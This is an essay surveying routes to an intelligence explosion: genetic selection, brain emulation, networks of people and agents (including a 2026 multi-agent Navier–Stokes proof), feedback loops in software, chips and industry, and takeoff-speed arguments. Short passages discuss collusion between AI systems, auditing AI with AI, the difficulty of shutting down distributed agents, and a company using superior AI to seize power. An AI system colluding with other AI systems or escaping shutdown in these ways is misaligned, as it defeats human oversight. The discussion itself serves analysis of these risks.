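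Editing could in principle go further than selection, since parents would no longer be limited to the variants already in their embryos. Jonathan Anomaly of the testing company Herasight told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away". His company is more interested in making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, which would provide many more embryos to choose from.

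In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed a more radical use of the same technique. A laboratory would make eggs and sperm from the selected embryos, combine them into new embryos, select again and repeat, which might fit several generations into a few years. But the gain in intelligence would arrive only when the final child grew up, so the cycle that matters for an explosion would stay about as long as before.

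### Running a brain in software

Whole brain emulation would move a human mind onto a computer. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary may reproduce their style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation reproduces the causal processes inside the brain, so it would either have the memory or lack it.

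To emulate a brain, researchers would record the activity of living neurons, then preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them. Software would trace the wiring from the images, and modellers would fit equations for how each neuron behaves. Scientists have mapped the complete wiring of adult fruit-fly brains, and the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. No one has yet recorded nearly all of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to capture each electrical spike.

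Mapping even a mouse brain would be expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the wiring diagram. AI should greatly reduce the second figure, but it is less clear how AI would help with learning. Most existing models leave out how connections change over hours and days, so an emulation based on them could think for a short while but couldn't form new memories. Researchers also can't easily measure those changes, because the most detailed imaging destroys the brain.

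The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, concludes that AGI will almost certainly come first. Even with superintelligent help, the remaining physical work would take about six months at best, and more realistically over a year.

Once an emulation existed, though, the length of a human generation would no longer limit progress. The emulation's owners could copy it, run it faster on better chips and set it to work on improving emulation. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expects employers to make vast numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally able people and typically run the copies at about a thousand times human speed. He expects wages to fall close to the cost of the hardware and the economy to double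 every month or so, without anyone having to design a smarter mind.

That makes it an explosion in the amount of thinking more than in its quality. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind running at great speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Copies of excellent researchers would do much better, since they could look for ways to improve themselves.

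Hardware may be a tighter constraint than Hanson's picture suggests. By the 2026 memo's estimate, one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. At the memo's middle figure of 20,000, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would support around 2,000 emulations. Running one a thousand times faster would take millions of chips on the same assumptions, and engineers might not be able to make that many work together.

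### Twenty-five years against six months

Fifty software generations of six months fit into one human generation of 25 years. If each software generation improved on the last by 10 per cent, as in Chalmers's example, the machines would pass a hundred times their starting ability. The genetic route would have produced one generation of adults, perhaps 7 IQ points ahead on average if its supporters are right. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but each human generation would need a far larger gain than selection can produce to keep pace.

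A long halt to AI would change this comparison, but the waits Amodei proposed are too short, because even twenty of them add up to five years at most.

Defenders of amplification can reply that it could change who directs an intelligence explosion even if AI alone advances faster. People still decide which systems to build, what to use them for and when to stop. A human-AI team may be the better choice for making these decisions even if it plays worse chess than the AI alone. If a person is going to decide anyway, the person with AI should be compared with the same person working alone, and the 2026 meta-analysis found a clear benefit from AI in that comparison.

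This is a good argument for improving the tools of the people in charge, but it holds only for a limited time. Vinge's point about competition applies here too, because a company that gets better results by leaving people out has a reason to do so. People who rely on AI for advice also need a way to know that the advice is honest. If AI develops quickly, only better tools, and perhaps simple interfaces, are likely to arrive in time. Emulation might let a trusted person supervise AI at machine speed, but 1 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2026 would support only about 20 such emulations.

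Vinge hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but admitted he couldn't. He worried that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, observes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. If amplification decides who directs the race, it may well favour those who could pay for it first.

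## Intelligence that grows across networks of people and machines

A group can become more capable while its members stay the same. It can recruit, divide the work better or spread new knowledge faster, without waiting for a new generation of children or a better brain. Some writers therefore expect an intelligence explosion, if one comes, to happen in a collective instead of a single mind.

### Vinge's networks

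Two of the routes Vinge listed, the Internet and Digital Gaia, work this way. His evidence in 1993 that a network and its users might "wake up" was modest. He thought the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity without Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where the people who ran those systems helped each other. He also wanted researchers to develop software that would make a small team more effective than its members, partly by keeping their expertise separate from their egos.

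Digital Gaia relies on embedded devices more than people. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, considered it a clear and credible route. He pointed out that any network can include only a few billion people, but its machine side has much more room to grow. If he was right, machines would eventually do most of the collective's thinking, even if nobody set out to exclude people.

Neither route comes with much explanation of how it would work. Usenet worked because people read the messages and knew what to do with them. Faster communication helps a group use what its members know, but that doesn't explain how the group would solve problems far beyond any member's ability, or how a better network would design one that is better still.

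### Research as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, describes how AI could speed up AI development without anything waking up. He divides the work of AI developers into fairly separate tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. If AI can gradually take over any human task, it can take over these too, and each one it takes over speeds up the rest.

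Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". A service is a bounded job that an AI system does for someone, and one such job is developing new services. Together, the services can eventually cover any task people ask for, even if no single system can. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) wrote that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

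Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends when it delivers the text. It doesn't need to redesign itself, because a separate development process builds the next version using experience from many copies. Recursive self-improvement then happens in the research system as a whole, while each released product stays fixed. He concludes that an agent that rewrites itself would be harder to build and would add nothing that the services couldn't provide.

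As this account predicted, AI now speeds up AI research mostly by writing code and running experiments for the next model, not by altering itself. But Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems, and developers instead trained general language models that translate, write programs and prove theorems. Looking back after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

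Drexler's claim that self-directed agents offer no extra value is also doubtful. Someone who wants to make money may well prefer an agent that finds its own ways to earn it to a menu of services. Drexler replies that people have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, since speed matters less in those decisions and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. That seems right for a government deciding whether to sign a treaty, but it is less convincing for a company whose rivals change their plans every hour.

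### Is intelligence social?

Drexler's argument concerns how people will organise AI research. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas make a broader claim, that intelligence itself comes from interaction between different perspectives. They cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the idea of a singularity, which they say people have long imagined as a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence. They call that vision "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect the next explosion to grow out of eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

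This criticism fits Vinge poorly. In the same essay he wrote that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" (a phrase from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky) with some very competent members. He imagined that pieces of such a mind could be copied and merged, and that it could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Evans and colleagues describe something very similar, in which an agent with a hard problem copies itself, gives each copy part of the work and recombines the results. Any copy that gets stuck can do the same. Their objection applies much better to the popular version of the intelligence explosion, in which one machine builds a cleverer one.

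They support their claim with history and with experiments on AI. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions produced new social units instead of better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, yet the accounting system as a whole worked.

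The primate example is weaker than the others. The usual explanation is that life in larger groups favoured individuals whose brains could track more relationships, so individual brains did improve. Language and writing are better examples, but people had to rely on better organisation because they couldn't enlarge their own brains. An AI developer can train a better model and also run more copies of it. So history gives good reason to think that organisation matters a great deal, but not that improving the individual would matter less.

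The experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Evans and Agüera y Arcas. The study compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models on 8,262 problems, and used another AI model to label the working. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch perspective, even when their texts were equally long.

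To find out whether this style causes better answers, Kim and colleagues examined a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that accompanies conversational expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on an arithmetic game in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, two small models rewarded only for correct answers in the right format began to produce self-questioning and shifts of perspective.

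This is good evidence that a model can reason better when its working resembles an argument. Evans and colleagues go further and say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. But the test in which accuracy doubled used one small model and one arithmetic game, and the comparison across thousands of problems shows only that the structure and the advantage are correlated.

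Every voice in these arguments comes from the same network, which raises a deeper difficulty. If one system can usefully debate itself, a single mind can have many of the benefits of a society, and that fits the single-sequence model well.

Human groups provide more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which groups beat individuals on many kinds of reasoning task, helped by balanced turn-taking and a range of viewpoints. But the members of these groups had broadly similar ability. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two did alone, so adding a weaker member can easily hurt a group's performance more than that member's different viewpoint helps it.

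### One project or many contributors?

Even if intelligence is social, one company might own the whole society. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this issue, which they called locality, on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and in person in 2011. *Tracing the steps*, a commentary on the 2011 debate, quotes Hanson asking whether a small nucleus would end up controlling all resources or the whole civilisation would take part. Yudkowsky's scenario was "a brain in a box" that improves by rewriting its own source code.

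Hanson argued from economic history that most progress comes from many small improvements. Any one firm invents only a few of those it uses, so he thought firms do better by trading than by trying to be self-sufficient. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could matter far more than many small ones. He also argued that an AI could apply each gain to itself without waiting for a market to spread it, and that AI systems with different designs might be unable to exchange what they had learned.

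Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in the same way about Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help them build better tools. Hanson took the case as a warning, since the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak to be a fair test, because the tools did not change their users' brains.

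The dispute depends on how much of the total progress one project can make by itself. Suppose 100 equally good projects each find one improvement a month. If they all publish, each has 100 improvements to use. If one project stops publishing but still reads the others' work, it has 100 and its rivals have 99. Secrecy alone gains it very little. To get far ahead, it must produce a large share of all improvements itself, or find some that are worth far more than the rest.

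The history of AI since 2008 favours Hanson on the first of these conditions. Advanced AI came from large companies that spent billions of dollars and combined many small engineering advances, not from a few people in a basement. The transformer, a fairly simple idea with enormous consequences, looks more like one of Yudkowsky's deep insights, but its inventors published it and the whole industry benefited.

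AI systems can also exchange some of what they learn. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one side pointed out that researchers can merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. The other replied that this works only if the networks share a starting point and their early training, which rules out most models from different companies. But one company's model can still learn from text that another's has written, much as people learn from books. The small model that Kim and colleagues altered was originally a Llama model from Meta, and it acquired its reasoning skills by training on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written.

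Automation could still undermine Hanson's position. With an AI workforce equivalent to millions of researchers, the scale Chan and colleagues estimated, one company might produce most of the world's improvements by itself. It could also keep its best model private so that nobody else could train on its output. The gap between leading and following developers would then be worth measuring.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

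OpenAI's work on fluid flow in September 2026 is the largest test so far of what a collective of AI agents can do. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, in which part of the fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time.

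On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 agents, all running on one unreleased model, found a proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check. The agents sent each other almost 5 million messages, and the computing cost several million dollars. Politis' *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem in 88 Hours* reports that the agents tried different approaches in parallel and shared information as they went.

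If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent, at a few dollars an hour. Each sent about 500 messages, roughly one every ten minutes. The 10,000 agents form almost 50 million possible pairs. Even if every message had gone to only one agent and no pair had exchanged a second message, nine in ten pairs would never have been in direct contact. A group of this size needs some way of deciding who hears about what. Evans and colleagues want AI developers to take this kind of organisational problem seriously.

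The group resembled a society in how it worked, but it had very little of the diversity that Evans and colleagues consider essential. All the agents had the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, and one company chose their goal, paid for their computers and could switch them off. The group seems to me better described as a very large team of copies.

It is also unclear how much the communication helped. A fair test would give the same model the same amount of computing but not let the agents exchange messages. If 10,000 isolated attempts did nearly as well, the success would be due mainly to a strong model and many attempts. OpenAI's earlier work on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. That is less than 1 per cent of the agent time the larger group used, but the problem was different, so the comparison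 doesn't separate the effect of group size from the difficulty of the task.

The agents also depended heavily on people outside the company. The strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations develops a singularity under an outside force. They did this by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. The combined force was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to make it smooth.

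Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic also attempted that step. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The two announcements came twelve hours apart.

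This case offers some support to both sides of the locality debate. Hanson could point to the published method, the rival team and the rumour that prompted OpenAI to start work, which all show knowledge spreading between contributors. Yudkowsky could reply that one company, using a model nobody else could use, went from hearing a rumour to having a proof in about a week. On balance, the case looks closer to Hanson's view, because OpenAI's lead was in the last step of a long shared effort. But just a few more steps of that kind, each made in private, would shift the balance towards Yudkowsky's.

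The quarrel over credit could make progress more local. Buckmaster appears to have suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work he and Alpöge did using OpenAI's models. According to Axios, the wider problem is whether scientists can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, they will share less, and companies with their own models will have a larger advantage over everyone who has to rent one.

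### When the collective runs away

An intelligence explosion doesn't require a single mind, though people sometimes find the collective picture reassuring because they assume it does. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, the number of neutrons can run away even though no individual neutron does. In Solomonoff's equations, a research community grows without limit. A collective can accelerate in the same way if each improvement spreads through it quickly enough.

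Drexler accepts this. He thinks automated AI research could proceed at a pace that "has no obvious limits", but he expects people to control it readily. In 1998, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff through fine-grained networks of devices as the most likely of his scenarios.

Friction slows a collective down, because its members have to find each other, agree on terms, check each other's work and protect their own interests. Evans and colleagues expect people to stay involved, which adds more friction and gives competitors a reason to leave people out. Copies of one model under one owner have much less friction, since they need no contracts and have no trade secrets to keep from each other. Runaway growth is therefore probably most likely in a collective of such copies, which is the kind least like the varied society that Evans and colleagues describe.

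They propose keeping control by building institutions for AI agents, with defined roles and powers that check one another, much as a court depends on the roles of judge, attorney and jury more than on who fills them. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. Drexler similarly argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Both ideas require the systems to be independent. A few companies supply most of the leading models, and if the auditor and the hiring algorithm run on the same model, they may well miss the same mistakes.

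Nobody could stop a worldwide market of agents, or Digital Gaia, by shutting down their own computers, as OpenAI could have done with its Navier–Stokes effort. Each participant could reasonably say that its contribution made no difference. Drexler also warns that companies and governments may seek power and resources through AI services even if none of the services has that goal itself.

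## Several feedback loops: software, chips and industry

A growing research community makes hardware cheaper in Solomonoff's model and software more efficient in the mechanism that Chan and colleagues describe. AI needs hardware and software, as well as the mines, power stations and factories required to turn chip designs into chips. An improvement in any of these can speed up the others, so progress may come from several connected feedback loops that run at different speeds.

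In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops for better software, better chips and more chips. They argue that if the software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, the other two could still cause one later.

### Three loops and their delays

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, training data and the way a finished model uses compute when it answers. The improved model then does the next round of research. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can make and test some improvements to an existing model in a day.

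In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. Better chips then run more AI researchers, which design better chips. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but the first batches add little to the stock already in use. Nvidia's sales growth suggests that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. An improved ASML machine takes longer to have an effect because someone must first build it and install it in a factory.

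In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories that make more chips, and the extra chips train AI that designs better robots. A chip factory takes years to build, so three years might allow only one new set of factories, compared with three renewals of the chip stock and twelve rounds of training.

| Loop | What improves | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
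|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Efficiency of AI methods | Training a model: about 3 months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Quality of chips | Renewing the stock of chips: about a year | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Number of chips | Building factories: years | 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The percentages are rough judgements by Davidson and colleagues. They assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, and they leave out regulation and conflict. A loop accelerates if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. For software, estimates from several areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, which is why the odds are about even. Returns have been higher for hardware, at about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research.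 But that research used laboratories and equipment as well as thought, and chips are now closer to their physical limits, so future returns should be lower.

Chip production is the feedback loop most likely to pass the break-even point. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots without inventing anything, so any improvement in their design takes the loop past that point. This is a strong argument, but it requires robots that can make everything they and their factories need, including ASML's lithography machines, which is much harder than one robot assembling another.

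So the fastest loop is the one most likely to run down, and the most dependable loop is the slowest.

The last column measures effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, software has room for about four such advances, chip technology for two and chip production for nearly two. Capturing all the Sun's energy from space would add another three.

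The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI to match top humans will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person needs to learn. Closing that gap accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven come from a guess about how far learning could improve on the human brain.

### Which explosion comes first, and who would control it

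AI will probably take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip researchers mostly work outside these companies, often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and need physical experiments. Production should come last because it requires advanced robots and a wide range of skills.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to build on each other in that order. A "software intelligence explosion" needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion adds better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion adds robots that make more chips. Later loops can also revive earlier ones, since a new kind of chip gives programmers new things to optimise.

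They describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that progress hardly pauses. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then slows until chips and factories catch up. In the gradual one, the feedback from software and chip technology together is too weak to accelerate progress. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, speeds up as robots expand industry, and eventually becomes extremely fast.

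The gradual scenario differs from the single-sequence model mainly in the order of events. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes first, whereas in the gradual scenario industry has to grow enormously before AI can get far beyond the human level. Everyone would have years of warning because they could see the construction, unlike in Vinge's account, where a research group changes the world within hours. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of hours or days very unlikely in any case, because training takes months and compute is limited.

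The division into three loops is partly for convenience. Ord separates new chipmaking tools from new chip designs, and lists fine-tuning a model and modifying the software around it as separate loops. The important differences between loops are how long their delays are and who controls the steps.

A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most of the chips and most leading developers are in the United States, so power could end up with one country or even one company, whose leaders might use that power to stage a coup. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on the semiconductor industry, which would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands some influence. A full-stack explosion would need mines, electricity and construction on a vast scale. China and the Gulf states might do well because they can expand industry quickly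 and may face fewer regulatory obstacles.

This partly resolves the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether one project could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky's picture fits a software explosion, and Hanson's fits a full-stack one. However, power would spread more widely in the later explosions only if the first had been small. After a large software explosion, a company with far better AI than anyone else might be able to dictate terms to its suppliers.

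### Machines that build machines

Robots that can build chip factories could build most other things too. An industrial explosion is a rapid expansion of physical production in which machines make more machines. It doesn't require AI to become more intelligent.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since industrial arms have been strong and precise for half a century and have mainly lacked good control. Before maintenance and the cost of running the AI, a $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, or in 25 weeks if it worked 40 hours a week.

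To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with companion tables of the equipment each industry holds. Binder applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it makes all its own inputs. Binder estimated that with robots in place of workers, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth could be that fast because a shortage of workers would no longer limit it. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and extra factories would be of little use without anyone to run them.

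The result does not depend on new inventions, so the objection that ideas get harder to find does not apply to it. It also holds if machines lack some abilities. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers, because everyone released from other work could move to the remaining tasks. Limits on raw materials would slow growth only modestly, since mining is about 1 per cent of output. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

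But the yearly doubling describes an economy that is already automated, and getting there would take longer. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

Recent experience with robots suggests that an industrial explosion would start slowly. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but still weren't everywhere six years later, possibly because they needed human maintenance and earned thin profits. Waymo has working driverless taxis, but it will need years to replace most ordinary ones because factories take time to build. Both companies depend on human labour, and full automation would remove the shortage of it. They are therefore good evidence about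 the first years of an industrial explosion but much weaker evidence about what would follow.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves, and finally factories build products atom by atom. The expansion could therefore begin before capable robots were common. They also discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. A pair of fruit flies can produce a couple of hundred adults in eight days, so living things can multiply that quickly. But a fly's tiny brain can't run other programs, so flies are weak evidence of how fast a machine could make general-purpose chips.

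If industry doubled every year, it would grow far faster than any economy in history, but still more slowly than effective compute in AI, which has recently grown about tenfold a year. If software progress continued at anything like that rate, AI would change a great deal before industry had doubled once.

The political effects could be larger than the economic ones. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years early would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder also warns that a state with automated industry and weapons would need its people as taxpayers and soldiers much less than governments historically have. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian countries could win the industrial race even if they lost the race to AGI.

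### When weak loops become strong together

Chip production depends on chip design, which depends on software, which in turn depends on chips. Judging each feedback loop separately can therefore underestimate their combined effect. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Progress also raises output, some of which funds more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, when the technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

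A version with two research fields and fixed spending is enough to show how this works. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the quality of chips. AI does the research in both fields, and the amount it can do is proportional to SᵖHᑫ, where p and q measure how much better software and better chips help. Further gains get harder as each field advances, so the growth rates are

growth of S = a × SᵖHᑫ ÷ Sᵇ and growth of H = c × SᵖHᑫ ÷ Hᵈ,

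where a and c are constants, and b and d measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive if

p/b + q/d > 1.

The first term is the strength of the software loop, and the second is the strength of the chip loop. Either can be below 1 as long as their sum is above 1.

In an example with p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and b = d = 1, doubling a technology makes the next percentage gain in it twice as hard. If only software improves, doubling S raises research output by a factor of 1.52, but the problems are twice as hard, so growth falls to 76 per cent of its previous rate. If only chips improve, the factor is 1.41, and growth falls to 71 per cent. Growth therefore keeps slowing if either technology improves alone. If both double, research output rises by a factor of 1.52 × 1.41, or about 2.14, which is slightly more than the increase in difficulty. Growth is then 7 per cent faster, and after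 ten such joint doublings it is twice as fast.

Money can make up a shortfall in the same way. If q were only 0.3, the sum would be 0.9 and growth would slow. But suppose better AI also brought in more revenue, and spending it on research raised research output by a further factor of 1.15 with each joint doubling. That would add about 0.2 to the sum, bringing it back to 1.1.

This is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and 90 per cent for all three loops. Each combination is more likely to accelerate than any of its loops alone. An export ban or a war that cut the link between chipmakers and AI developers could therefore split one accelerating system into two that slow down.

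In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fully automated software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reached a mathematical singularity within six years. But Ord argues that a mathematical singularity requires ever shorter cycles, and chip factories take years to build. The six years are therefore better understood as the time by which the model must stop describing reality, perhaps after a period of very fast growth. Ord also points out that the model tracks how cheaply AI can do research at the human level. Smarter AI would be an additional source of progress, so the model may underestimate progress in that respect.

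The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. It depends heavily on that condition, so a reader who expects automation to stall at the last few tasks can accept all of the mathematics and still not expect an explosion.

Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion from a review of economic models. Automating production so that machines can copy themselves raises growth dramatically in all the main cases, while automating research may not do so by itself. Industry may therefore be the most dependable route to explosive growth, even though most discussion of an intelligence explosion concentrates on software.

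### What products teach researchers

Long before AI could do research, economists and historians of technology had a similar argument about the model in which innovation moves one way, from research to product. Some writers trace this model to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*, but Godin credits the economist W. Rupert Maclaurin, who in the 1940s and 1950s described innovation as a series of steps.

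Kline and Rosenberg made the best-known criticism of the model in 1986, in *An Overview of Innovation*. They objected that it had no path by which failures in testing, problems in production or complaints from customers could change the design. They also denied that research usually comes first. Engineers mostly start with a design and use what they already know, and they turn to research when that knowledge isn't enough. People built and improved bicycles for a century without an adequate theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright. Thomas Edison, who had little respect for mathematicians, had to hire one to analyse the circuits his lighting system needed.

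Their alternative, the "chain-linked model", keeps a central chain from design to marketing but adds feedback from every later stage to the earlier ones. It places research alongside the whole chain, so engineers can use it at any point. Products also help science directly by supplying instruments and machines.

Much of the benefit of an invention comes after its launch. American power stations needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. This almost eightfold gain came from hotter boilers, better alloys and many other small changes, rather than from any single dramatic invention. In oil refining, the economist John Enos found that improving a new process cut costs by more per year than introducing it had.

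*In defence of the linear model* (2010) defends the one-way model, arguing that many criticisms of it rest on loose interpretations and unwarranted assumptions. Kline and Rosenberg themselves accepted that research sometimes starts a revolution, as it did with semiconductors and lasers. Similarly, AI researchers published the transformer design before anyone had built today's chatbots on it. But a model that explains where a technology started may be a poor guide to how fast it improves afterwards, and an intelligence explosion depends on the speed of improvement.

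The use of AI feeds back into research in several ways. Users show developers where a model fails, including on tasks that no test covers. Their corrections and the answers they accept can become training data. Their payments finance the next model, which is the economic loop in the 2026 growth model. AI companies' demand also now influences chipmakers, much as the early car industry, in Kline and Rosenberg's account, pushed its suppliers to improve oil refining, glass, rubber and steel. This part of the chip loop works through ordinary customers, so it began before AI could do much chip research.

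In some fields, therefore, a laboratory can't improve AI by reasoning alone. A system that designs drugs has to wait for trials, and a robot that works in the laboratory may fail in a real warehouse. The more an improvement depends on such experience, the more the speed of progress depends on deployment, which customers, regulators and competitors influence.

AI research is unusual because developers can use their own products to build the next ones. A company's researchers can use a new coding model the day it is ready, see where it fails and train its successor on those failures. They can get feedback within hours, while a car maker may wait years. That makes the software loop the most likely place for a sudden acceleration, and also the hardest for outsiders to see. A company that kept its best model private would lose revenue and some useful feedback from customers, but it would keep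 the users who matter most for building the next model, its own researchers.

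## The case for gradual acceleration without a threshold

A feedback loop in AI progress can start gradually, without a threshold. An AI that saves researchers an hour a week is already part of one, even if it is worse than they are at nearly everything. People who expect gradual acceleration think each improvement in AI will speed up the world a little more. They expect weaker machines to have made the economy grow very fast by the time a machine surpasses people at every intellectual task.

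### A slightly worse machine comes first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for this view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so someone builds it earlier. If an extremely intelligent AI could transform the economy, a slightly less intelligent one could transform it almost as much. Christiano therefore expected AI that makes the economy grow by 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100 per cent, probably years before.

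Investors have a reason to fund less capable AIs before the most powerful ones. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have spent half as much on an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is excellent at it.

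Slightly worse machines almost certainly come first, but their effect may be much smaller, because a machine with 95 per cent of another's ability may be far less than 95 per cent as useful.

Christiano proposed a test to make "gradual" precise, which the research group AI Impacts later compared with economic history. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows by just under 3 per cent a year. A four-year doubling needs average growth of 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 per cent. Christiano was never sure that takeoff would be slow by this definition, and later put the chance of a one-year doubling without a prior four-year doubling at about 30 per cent.

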